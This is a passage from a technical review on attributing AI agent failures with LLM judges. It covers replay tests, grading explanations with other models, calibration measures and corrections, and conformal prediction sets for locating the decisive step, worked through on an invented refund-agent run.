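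Replay, with its placebo, is the most reliable check because a well-written explanation can't change its result. But it tests whether the proposed correction works, not whether the explanation is true. For example, a judge might wrongly conclude that the search returned only the old policy, and propose searching again for the newest version. The agent would then find the right policy and succeed, even though the explanation was false.

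To test an explanation, a team has to change the factor it names. Suppose one explanation of step 3 is that the agent overlooked the dates, and another is that it saw them but preferred the more detailed document. The team can make the dates prominent in the search results and have the agent choose again several times. If the agent now usually opens the current policy, but rarely does so with the original results, the first explanation gains support. If nothing changes, the second becomes more likely. This test takes as much computing as any other replay, and someone also has to work out where the explanations differ, so it is most worthwhile for recurring failures.

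### Grading explanations with another model

People can't read every explanation, so teams often have another model grade them. The grader may share the judge's bias toward plausible explanations. Without a reference answer, it must assess a claim backed by specific and coherent support, as Cai and colleagues' judges did. It may also find the same explanations plausible as the judge did, especially if the two models are related. A team could then improve its judge's scores by making the explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

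Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, compared three model graders with 12 people on 24 explanations of software bugs. The graders agreed with individual people 86% of the time on whether an explanation identified the problem, 74% on whether its causal chain was clear, and 88% on whether a developer could act on it. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that models are a reliable proxy on these criteria, but correcting for chance weakens that conclusion. People passed 78% of the explanations for a clear causal chain and the models passed 93%, so agreement by chance would be

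0.78 × 0.93 + 0.22 × 0.07 ≈ 0.74

which is as high as the agreement they measured. Kappa is therefore about zero on this criterion, and about 0.1 or lower on the other two. The sample is partly responsible, because people considered most of the explanations good, which left little for the graders to distinguish.

Better support comes from tests in which models used the explanations to fix the bugs. With the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a fix that passed the previously failing test in 89% of attempts, compared with 34% for the lowest-scoring quarter and 50% with no explanation. These figures come from attempts in which the model had three kinds of evidence about the bug, such as the code, the failing test or the error message. The scores evidently reflect how useful an explanation is to some extent, and a poor explanation may be worse than none. But the combination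 of evidence differed between attempts, and a more informative combination would improve both the explanation and the fix. The scores also included simple checks of readability and references to the code, and all of the bugs came from a set of 12.

Giving the grader a reference should reduce the problem, since it then compares two explanations instead of judging one by how well it reads. On MP-Bench, In and colleagues use their annotators' merged explanations as the reference, and three graders rank the judges in much the same order. This agreement rules out one grader's quirks as the cause of the ranking, but not a preference that all three share.

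A team can test its grader by mixing false diagnoses from the swap test with true ones, without telling the grader what proportion are false. If the grader passes the $400 story, its scores aren't evidence that the judge's explanations are correct. If it rejects most of the false diagnoses, it can do most of the grading while people check a random sample of the explanations it passed, reading the run before the explanation each time.

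## Measuring and correcting the judge's confidence

People can check only a sample of a judge's diagnoses, so a team needs a way to tell which ones are likely to be wrong. The judge's own confidence is the obvious candidate. But unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, a diagnosis can be right in one sense and wrong in another, so the team first has to decide which sense a stated 90% refers to.

### What the confidence is about

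Suppose a judge blames step 6 of the refund run, proposes paying $20 there, and states 90% confidence.

| What the 90% refers to | Result on the refund run | Does 90% fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 6 is the labelled step (the decisive one) | The label is step 3 | No |
| Most experts would name step 6 as the cause | One of three did | No |
| Step 6 is a mistake | All three annotators marked it | Yes |
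| Paying $20 at step 6 makes the run succeed | It did in 5 of 5 continuations | Yes |

One run can't show whether a judge is calibrated. A judge that often names the harmful step instead of the decisive one will look overconfident when scored against expert labels and well calibrated when scored against replay. Both results will be correct, because the two methods measure different things.

A judge's calibration also depends on how detailed a diagnosis its confidence covers. Xu and Gao asked GPT-4.1 to name the agent, the step and the type of error in a single response. It got the step right in 50.8% of runs and all three right in 25.1%. If it had stated 50% confidence every time, it would have been well calibrated about the step but twice as confident as it should be about the whole diagnosis. On the longer Who&When runs, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that GPT-4o named the right agent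 in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%.

Causal repair compares two success rates, so a judge needs to express its confidence as two probabilities: the chance that the agent succeeds after the correction and the chance that it succeeds with its original action. For step 3 of the refund run, the estimates from replay were about 80% and 20%.

An agent's confidence in its own work can likewise refer to its current decision or to the whole run. At step 4 of the refund run, the agent decides correctly, but the run is already heading for failure. Earlier training methods calibrated an agent's confidence against the correctness of its current decision. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained it against the outcome of the whole run. In a household text game, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. *Last Step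 Matters* (2026) found that confidence stated at the final step separated failed runs from successful ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Both results help detect failures, but an agent that suspects a failure may still not know where it began.

The prompt should specify which probability the judge is to estimate, because "How confident are you in this diagnosis?" can be interpreted in more than one way. A team that restarts runs automatically should ask how likely the run is to succeed after the correction, while a team that sends doubtful diagnoses to experts should ask how likely the experts are to agree with the diagnosis.

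### Three measures on one example

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. AUROC measures whether right diagnoses tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. For N diagnoses with stated confidence p_i, where y_i is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong:

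ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | acc_b − conf_b |

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

AUROC = P( p_i > p_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0 ), counting ties as half

Here b is a group of diagnoses with similar confidence, n_b is its size, acc_b is the share that are right and conf_b is their average confidence. Take 100 invented diagnoses:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
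| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23.

A right diagnosis stated at 0.9 confidence has a Brier score of 0.01, and a wrong one has a score of 0.81. The judge's average over all 100 diagnoses is 0.302, which is worse than the 0.249 it would have scored by always stating 0.53, the overall share of right diagnoses.

AUROC compares each of the 53 right diagnoses with each of the 47 wrong ones, which makes 2,491 pairs. The right diagnosis has the higher confidence in 990 pairs, and the two tie in 921. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (990 + 460.5) / 2,491 = 0.58. The judge is only slightly more confident when it is right.

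The constant judge has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so a team shouldn't report ECE alone. ECE also comes out too high in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated judge that stated 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for groups of these sizes would have an average ECE of about 0.07, because the share of correct diagnoses in each group varies by chance. With ten groups of ten, the average would be about 0.12. So an ECE of 0.10 on 100 diagnoses is hardly evidence of miscalibration, while 0.23 clearly is.

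AUROC can be misleading if the team calculates it over steps instead of diagnoses. Jin and colleagues pooled all steps of the Who&When runs and measured how well ReCast's scores separated labelled steps from the rest. AUROC was 0.81, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.30. That area falls when many of the high-scoring steps are false alarms. Most steps in a run are easy to rule out, and giving them low scores raises AUROC but doesn't help anyone choose between the last few candidates.

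### Scoring a divided label

All three measures assume that each diagnosis is right or wrong. When experts disagree, counting the majority's answer as right distorts the measured calibration. Suppose two of three experts name step 3 in each of 100 runs. A judge that names step 3 with 67% confidence matches the experts' split, but it is scored as right every time, so it looks underconfident by 33 points. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) made this objection and proposed comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers.

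For a single named step, the simplest version is to score the judge against an expert drawn at random. If a share q of the experts name the step and the judge states p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

One of three annotators named step 6 of the refund run, so a judge that states 0.9 for it scores 0.54, and one that states 0.33 scores 0.22. In both scores, 0.22 comes from disagreement among the annotators, which no judge can remove. Scores are therefore comparable only between judges tested on the same runs. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps a version of ECE based on the same random draw, because it describes the overconfidence a user would experience, and reports it alongside the Brier score and log loss.

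When only a few annotators label each item, the share who choose each label is noisy, but correcting a model's confidence can still bring it closer to those shares. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied classifiers that rate the severity of cyberbullying, with five human labels per comment. For a model trained on majority labels, a simple correction, also fitted only to majority labels, cut the Brier distance between the model's confidence and the annotators' shares from 0.294 to 0.182. This closed about half the gap to the lowest distance possible with five labels.

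### Asking the judge for a number

The easiest source of confidence is to have the judge state a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 14 models on JudgeBench, where a judge chooses between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. A selection of their results, with ECE on the same scale as above:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
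|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 |

The weaker judges were mostly worse calibrated, because they stated high confidence whether or not they could do the task. Diagnosis is hard even for current models, so judges that diagnose agent failures may also be overconfident.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones. More reasoning generally helped. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six frontier models either didn't predict whether their answers were right or tended to be higher when they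 were wrong. Average confidence also differed reliably between models, so a team can't conclude from 90% by one judge and 75% by another that the first diagnosis is more likely to be right.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the right legal holding from a list or decline to choose. When the list contained no right answer, the model still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. This result should worry builders of diagnosing judges most, because a diagnosing judge faces the same situation when no single step is decisive.

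Changing the prompt can make a judge's stated confidence more accurate. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations. When judges checked whether a text was faithful to its source, the warning alone lowered calibration error by 3.6 percentage points for five newer flagship models and 4.5 for five older ones. Having the judge argue for both answers before deciding spread the stated confidence levels more widely but barely changed the error. The two changes together lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the newer models' by 0.7. With both, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 9.1% to 3.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 13.1% to 11.2%. The warning is easy to try on any judge, but it may not suit one that is already too cautious, because it only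 pushes confidence down.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a judge's confidence can be the probability of the token that states its answer. For a choice between A and B with raw scores l_A and l_B, the confidence in A is

e^(l_A) / ( e^(l_A) + e^(l_B) )

For a diagnosis, it would be the probability of the token "6" compared with those of the other step numbers.

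Many commercial models no longer expose these probabilities. According to Hsiao's survey of models released up to March 2026, Claude models never have, Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.4 returns them for at most the top five tokens, and only in some configurations. Five tokens are too few to cover even the eight steps of the refund run, and in a longer run the step number may take several tokens.

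Even where the probabilities are available, they may be useless. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against evidence and answer in a structured format. At least 99.4% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong. This would be expected from a judge that reasons before it answers. After it has written "so the refund at step 6 caused the failure", it is almost certain to give "6" as its answer.

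For three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. Their AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49 in all six tests, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. A team with enough labels could detect this and reverse the scores, but the reversal might not hold for other kinds of failure.

### Asking again, and asking other models

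A team without access to token probabilities can run the judge several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as its confidence. Tian and colleagues sampled each judge ten times, but the judges were still overconfident. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.47, and Mistral-Nemo's fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. Repeated sampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all agree with it.

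For diagnoses, the best evidence is the repeat test by Canale and Soulis, in which GPT-6 Luna chose the same step both times in 74% of failures. If each failure has one right step and the two answers are independent, the model can be right at most about 86% of the time, since 0.86² ≈ 0.74. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a judge that blamed the last payment in every run would always agree with itself and might never be right.

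Disagreement between samples is also a poor guide to whether a repair will work. One answer might name step 3 of the refund run and another step 6, and correcting either one might help. Across the 62 failures, the causal repair of the first answer correlated at 0.58 with that of the second, so a model that repaired a failure once was likely, but far from certain, to repair it again. A reworded prompt led the model to name the same step as the original in 71% of failures, barely less often than repeating the original prompt did, so most of the instability comes from sampling.

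Two samples are too few to estimate the judge's confidence in any one diagnosis, because they can only match or differ. If the judge would choose a step 70% of the time, ten samples estimate that rate with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Other models make different random mistakes, so their agreement could carry more information. In ReplayRCA, two models chose the same step in 62% of comparisons. A model that chose the other models' most common step had an average causal repair of +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 when it chose a different one. Some of this gap is probably because models agree on easy failures, which are also easier to repair. That would weaken a claim that agreement makes a diagnosis better, but a confidence score only has to predict success. The serious weakness is that related models share mistakes, which also affects labels from model votes.

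Tian and colleagues have another model read the judges' verdicts and reasons before it decides, and they report better calibration than with voting. A version that diagnoses agent failures would need protection from persuasive but false explanations, since the final model would read several of them.

### Activations and written checks

With an open model, a team can read confidence from the activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe on the judge's activations at its last token to predict whether its verdict was right, using the Brier score as the training objective. They then tested six judges on two benchmarks that the probe had not trained on:

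| Source of confidence | ECE on JudgeBench (hard) | ECE on RewardBench (easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.11 to 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Majority share of ten samples | 0.11 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Probe | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

On the easier benchmark, all six judges were better calibrated when they stated their confidence as a number than when the probe estimated it. The probe gives cautious estimates, and a judge that is nearly always right is only slightly miscalibrated when it claims near-certainty. Judges that diagnose agent failures are often wrong, so the probe's caution would probably suit them. The main obstacle is a lack of training data. The probe was trained on about 23,000 comparisons with known answers, whereas sets of agent failures with human labels contain a few hundred runs.

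The probes that Zheng and colleagues trained to find the labelled step are not a ready substitute. The study measured only their accuracy. Training also gives the labelled step extra weight because each run has only one. This inflates the scores, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance that the step is the labelled one.

VERDI works with closed models too, because it uses only what the judge has written. The judge lists the claims it must verify, checks each against the evidence, and then gives a verdict. A program derives three scores from this text:

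- the share of checks whose conclusion agrees with the verdict
- how one-sided the results are across claims
- the share of quoted passages that really occur in the source

A logistic regression combines the scores with simple features such as length and the number of hedging words. For a judge that blames step 3 of the refund run, the checks might test whether the search returned both policies, whether the agent opened the old one, and whether 20% of $200 is $40. If the text quotes an order value of $400 instead of $200, the quotation score falls.

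| Judge | AUROC of VERDI's score on public benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models | 0.56 to 0.70 |

On three kinds of check in the company's system, the score flagged 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts for human review, and these contained 71% to 88% of its errors. This is a good result for a method that needs no extra model calls. But for 59% of the errors on FEVER, a public benchmark, at least 80% of the written checks agreed with the wrong verdict. The method detects judges that contradict themselves, so it would miss a false account of the refund run that was coherent and used only accurate quotations.

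The agreement score also needs adapting. In fact-checking, one invented claim out of three is enough for a "no" verdict, although the two true claims count against that verdict. Similarly, one wrong choice can make a run fail even if every other step was fine. For a diagnosis, the program should therefore count the checks for and against the named cause, rather than the steps that look good or bad.

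### Correcting the numbers

Whatever the source, a team can convert the raw confidence into a better one by fitting a map to diagnoses whose correctness it knows. With σ for the logistic function and logit(s) = ln( s / (1 − s) ), two common maps are

temperature scaling: g(s) = σ( logit(s) / T )

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ( a · logit(s) + b )

Binning is simpler still, and replaces each confidence with the share of right diagnoses in its group. On the 100 invented diagnoses, the maps give:

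| Method | 0.9 becomes | 0.7 becomes | 0.5 becomes | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.302 | 0.58 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.245 | 0.58 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.35, b = −0.35 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.243 | 0.58 |
| Binning | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.243 | 0.58 |

The ECE values make the maps look better than they are, because they were computed on the same diagnoses used to fit the maps. AUROC doesn't change because none of the maps alters the order of the scores. The corrected confidence is calibrated but still not very informative. Its Brier score is hardly better than the 0.249 that a constant confidence would get, and no correction of this kind can improve it much. Separating right from wrong diagnoses more reliably requires a better source of confidence.

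Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, which is a bigger drawback for judges that diagnose failures than for those that give pass-or-fail verdicts. If a judge names the labelled step in 30% of runs but always states a confidence of 0.9, temperature scaling can at best lower the 0.9 to about 0.5. Platt scaling can lower it to 0.3.

### Carrying a map to another task

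Labels are expensive, so a team will be tempted to fit the map on one kind of run and use it on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, audited 1,176 such transfers, covering 13 judges and eight tasks, such as mathematics, coding and summarisation. In the 448 transfers of the main test, they compared maps fitted on another task with maps fitted on just 16 labels from the new one:

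| Map | Transfers where it made the Brier score worse | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted on another task | 34% | −0.052 |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | 13% | −0.147 |
| Platt, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 12% | −0.136 |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 9% | −0.171 |

The judges in this test were small models with poor raw confidence (an average ECE of 0.39), so almost any reasonable map could help. For four stronger judges, a Platt map fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers. It also hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average, while a map fitted on 16 labels from the new task helped that judge and never did harm.

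A transfer between two tasks can be unsafe even when the judge's accuracy is similar on both. For example, a judge might state a confidence of 0.75 for half of its answers and 0.25 for the rest, and be right half the time on each task. On the first task, its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so the ECE is 0. On the second, the answers stated at 0.75 are right 25% of the time and those stated at 0.25 are right 75% of the time, so the ECE is 0.5. In the audit, the difference in accuracy between tasks was only weakly related to the damage from transfer, with a correlation of 0.25 and an interval that included zero.

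Afrin and Shihab also found that a map can improve the probabilities but worsen decisions. They accepted answers above a confidence of 0.5 and assigned a fixed penalty for leaving the others undecided. Platt maps fitted on the other tasks pushed so many scores below 0.5 that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73. In the invented example, a rule that applies repairs when confidence is above 0.8 would act on 50 diagnoses before the correction and none after it. A team therefore has to reset its thresholds whenever it changes the map.

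VERDI's learned weights have a similar problem, but in this case even the ranking of verdicts failed to transfer. Weights fitted to the company's own data separated right from wrong verdicts on news summaries with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for weights fitted to the summaries.

### From verdicts to diagnoses

Most of this evidence comes from scoring judges, which choose between two answers or check a claim. None of these studies asked a judge how confident it was in its choice of decisive step, and ReplayRCA's prompt doesn't include that question. A diagnosing judge chooses among dozens of steps, so a confidence of 20% can be well calibrated and useful, whereas a judge with two options would switch to the other if it were only 20% confident in the first.

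The closest study, *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), estimated confidence in the causes that language models proposed for cloud-service incidents at a large company. The best model's causes were right in 43.4% of cases, and engineers often couldn't tell at first sight which were right. In one example, the model blamed outdated firmware for machines that failed after an upgrade, but the real cause was an error in how the operating system grouped processors.

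One estimator, built on GPT-4, first scores whether similar past incidents contain enough evidence to assess the new one, then scores the proposed cause. A map fitted on 2,000 incidents combines the two scores, and the resulting confidence was well calibrated on 3,000 others. Without the evidence score, the confidence was poorly calibrated. GPT-4 also labeled the causes right or wrong by comparing them with the engineers' findings, so some of its errors may have affected both the labels and the confidence. The evidence score is still worth borrowing. A judge could rate whether the record contains enough to identify a cause before it rates its confidence in one.

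The findings that most need repeating on diagnoses are the size of the overconfidence, the effect of the warning in the prompt, and the direction of token probabilities. The transfer test matters too, because a team may want to fit the map on injected errors, which are easy to produce. A map fitted that way would give the probe that Xu and Gao tested a confidence of about 78%, but fewer than a third of the probe's diagnoses of natural failures are right.

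### A procedure for a team's own judge

1. Choose the event, write it into the prompt, and use the same event to score the answers. Allow "no single step" as an answer.
2. Divide the labelled natural failures into three parts: one for choosing the prompt, one for fitting the map and one for the final test. Keep all runs of the same task in the same part. Reusing the runs that selected the prompt would make the judge look more accurate than it is, and the map would then leave it overconfident.
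3. Start with a stated number and the warning about overconfidence. Add repeated samples or scores from written checks if they raise AUROC on the fitting runs by enough to justify the cost.
4. Fit a Platt map, which has only two parameters. Binning needs more data, since even 50 diagnoses in a group determine its accuracy only to within about 14 points.
5. Check each type of failure separately. A judge that always states 80% might be right on 70% of bad tool calls and 30% of planning mistakes. If the two are equally common, a single map turns the 80% into 50%, which is wrong for both. With perhaps 50 or more labels per type, the team can give each type its own b and share a between them. The types must be ones that the team knows before anyone verifies the diagnosis, such as the kind of task, the length of the run or the category that the judge names.
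6. On the test runs, report ECE, the Brier score next to that of a constant, and AUROC. Resample whole tasks to get an interval for each. In the invented example, the average overconfidence of 0.23 has an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.33 if the runs are independent. To see how much ECE chance alone would produce, simulate outcomes that match the stated confidence exactly and recalculate it.
7. Label a fresh sample whenever the agent, its tools, the judge or the judge's prompt changes. A new reasoning setting counts as a change of judge. Fifty new failures are enough to reveal a shift of 15 to 20 points in average overconfidence, but not one of 5.

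## Reporting a set of candidate steps, or no diagnosis

Calibrated confidence helps a developer decide how far to trust a named step, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. A judge that rates steps 3 and 6 of the refund run equally suspicious still has to pick one if its answer format requires a single step. It could instead report a set of steps that probably contains the labelled one, or give no diagnosis. Both options can come with a statistical guarantee, but each guarantee covers less than it may seem to.

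### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction turns a judge's scores into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs a score for every step, low when the judge thinks the step is likely to be the labelled one, and n labelled runs for calibration. If α is the share of runs in which a team accepts missing the labelled step, the procedure is:

1. In each calibration run, take the score of the labelled step.
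2. Sort these n scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. In a new run, report every step that scores at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration runs and 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and k is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so the threshold is the 16th smallest score.

We can justify this rule by ranking the score of the new run's labelled step alongside the 19 others. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The set contains the labelled step exactly when that rank is 16 or lower, which has a probability of 16 in 20. The argument doesn't require the scores to be probabilities or the judge to be accurate.

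The 80% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With 19 runs, one team in twenty would get a threshold whose true coverage is below 64%. With 92 runs, half of Who&When, one in twenty would get coverage below about 74%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that with n calibration runs, no finite threshold is valid when α is below 1/(n + 1), so a team needs at least 9 runs for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%.

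### Sets of consecutive steps

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to failed agent runs. In its simplest version, the plain set, each step's score is 1 minus the judge's estimated probability that the step contains the decisive error. Suppose the judge's estimates for the eight steps of the refund run are 0.35 for steps 3 and 6 and 0.05 for each of the others. Steps 3 and 6 then score 0.65 and the others score 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.7, the plain set is steps 3 and 6.

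In a long run, a plain set can be scattered over many places, which makes it tedious to read. Feng and colleagues therefore developed three methods that return consecutive steps:

- **Left filtering** removes steps from the start and keeps a stretch that reaches the end.
- **Right filtering** removes steps from the end and keeps a stretch that begins at step 1.
- **Two-way filtering** keeps the steps that both of the others would keep.

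A stretch's score is the sum of the judge's estimates in it, divided by the number of steps in the whole run. For right filtering on the refund run, the scores are:

| Last step in the stretch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimate for that step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum so far, divided by 8 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.125 |

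To calibrate, the team computes the same quantity for each of its 19 runs, stopping the sum at the labelled step. Suppose the 16th smallest result is 0.07. In the refund run, the longest stretch whose sum is at most 0.07 ends at step 5, so the set is steps 1 to 5.

This set contains step 3, which annotator A named, but not step 6, which B named. If the calibration labels mark decisive steps, the refund run counts as a success for the method. The 80% guarantee then doesn't cover how often the sets contain the point of no return. A team that cares about B's kind of cause has to calibrate on labels that follow B's rule. Those labels would tend to mark later steps, so the threshold would be higher and the sets longer.

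Each method also needs its own threshold. At 0.07, left filtering keeps steps 4 to 8, which overlap with steps 1 to 5 only at steps 4 and 5, the two harmless checks. Calibration for two-way filtering avoids this by using the larger of the two sums for each labelled step, which generally raises the threshold. At 0.115, for example, two-way filtering would return steps 3 to 6.

### Valid coverage without skill

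Feng and colleagues tested the methods on Who&When with GPT-4o mini as the judge. One version used a single prompt, and another averaged four prompts that asked for different attitudes, such as sceptical or conservative. The prompts included the correct answer to the task. At 80% coverage, the sets removed this share of each run on average:

| Method | Single prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
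| Plain set | 20% | 19% |
| Left filtering | 12% | 12% |
| Right filtering | 31% | 30% |
| Two-way filtering | 19% | 22% |

A developer using the best of these sets would still have to read more than two thirds of the run. The plain sets are no better than chance, since keeping each step at random with 80% probability would also include the labelled step 80% of the time and remove 20% of the run. On runs with injected errors, the single-prompt judge picked the labelled step 11.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random guessing. Its coverage was still valid because a weak judge gets a loose threshold, which makes its sets large enough to include the labelled step at the required rate.

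Right filtering beat chance, but probably not because the judge read the runs well. Suppose a judge gives every step the same estimate. The sum up to a step then depends only on how far through the run the step lies, so right filtering keeps the same opening fraction of every run. If 80% of the labelled steps fall in the first 70% of their runs, filtering with these estimates removes the last 30% of each run and has valid coverage. Labelled steps in Who&When mostly come early, which also inflates step accuracy, so position alone could account for much of the 31%.

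The injected runs support this reading. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to score steps in maths problems, which raised accuracy to 73.1%, though part of that may come from traces of the injection. On one set of runs with mostly early errors, the plain sets removed 21% of each run with the prompted judge and 78% with the fine-tuned one, while right filtering removed 64% and 65%. Feng and colleagues see it as an advantage that the judge matters so little to right filtering, since a team can use the method with a simple judge. But it also means that a short set from right filtering doesn't show that the judge is good. A team should compare the set's removal rate with the rate right filtering achieves using a judge that gives every step the same score, calibrated on the same runs.

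Stronger judges should produce smaller sets. In CatchBench, DeepSeek-R1's top three steps, about a third of a typical run, included the labelled step in 75% of the shorter Who&When runs. That result comes with no guarantee and excludes the longer runs, but it suggests that much of the size of Feng and colleagues' sets comes from using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

A small set is no safer than a large one. If half of a team's sets are small and contain the labelled step 65% of the time, and the other half are large and contain it 95% of the time, overall coverage is 80%. A team that plans to act only on small sets should measure their coverage separately.

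The word "conformal" can also refer to a guarantee about false alarms. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on successful runs to predict how a language model's internal representation changes from step to step, then flags steps that depart too far from the prediction. It sets the threshold on successful runs too, so that about 20% of normal steps exceed it (α = 0.2). This limits false alarms but doesn't control how often the flagged steps include the cause of a failure, so α = 0.2 doesn't mean 80% coverage. On Who&When, the flagged steps included the labelled step in 33% of runs. The method's practical advantages are that it needs no labelled failures and takes milliseconds per run.

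### Restarting an agent from the set

A set of consecutive steps suggests a natural place to restart a failed run, namely just before its first step. If the set contains the decisive error, the restart comes early enough to avoid it. Feng and colleagues tested this on maths problems with injected errors, using the fine-tuned judge. They gave the restarted agents the failed record and told them to avoid its mistakes. The table shows how often the restarted runs succeeded:

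| Position of most errors | Restart at the judge's top step | Plain set | Left filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Middle | 67% | 59% | 68% |
| Late | 71% | 70% | 75% |

With 100 runs per row and standard deviations of 4 to 5 points, left filtering's lead over the single top step could easily be luck. On the runs with late errors, the plain sets went back far enough every time and the top step did so in 86% of runs, but their success rates were practically the same. The experiment also has no placebo.

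On runs like those in Who&When, the method would save little work. Right filtering produced the smallest sets there, but its sets always begin at step 1, so restarting from them means repeating the whole task. With left filtering, a team would still have to redo 88% of each run. If steps take little time or money to repeat, the team may as well start over. The sets are also too large to help much when repeating steps is slow or expensive, or has side effects such as issuing a second refund.

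### When the guarantee breaks

The argument about ranks assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. Randomly sampled failures from one agent satisfy this assumption if the same judge reads them all and they are labelled under the same guideline, but changing the agent usually violates it.

Suppose the refund company cleans up its policy documents, so the agent no longer opens old versions. Most of the remaining failures now happen at the payment step. Right filtering would still use a threshold calibrated on early mistakes, so its sets would often stop too soon. These sets might look like the old ones, so only new labels would show the problem. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* recommends recalibrating on fresh data whenever the agent is updated.

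Changing the judge's settings can also break the guarantee, even if the judge is nominally the same model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and numerical precision at which eight small models ran. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro with a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration. It fell to 63.9% when they differed, and to 50.8% with the worst mismatch for each model. Coverage fell less on other tasks, and no simple ordering of the settings predicted the size of the drop. A team that doesn't control its judge's settings can calibrate under each plausible combination and use the highest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all of the paper's tests but produced larger sets.

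Accuracy does not reliably reveal a loss of coverage. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two models kept 77% to 78% accuracy on network traffic from a new dataset while their coverage fell to zero. Their confidence no longer cleared the threshold, so 96% to 100% of their sets were empty. An empty set never contains the right answer, so at 80% coverage at most about a fifth of sets should be empty. A team can count empty sets every day without labels.

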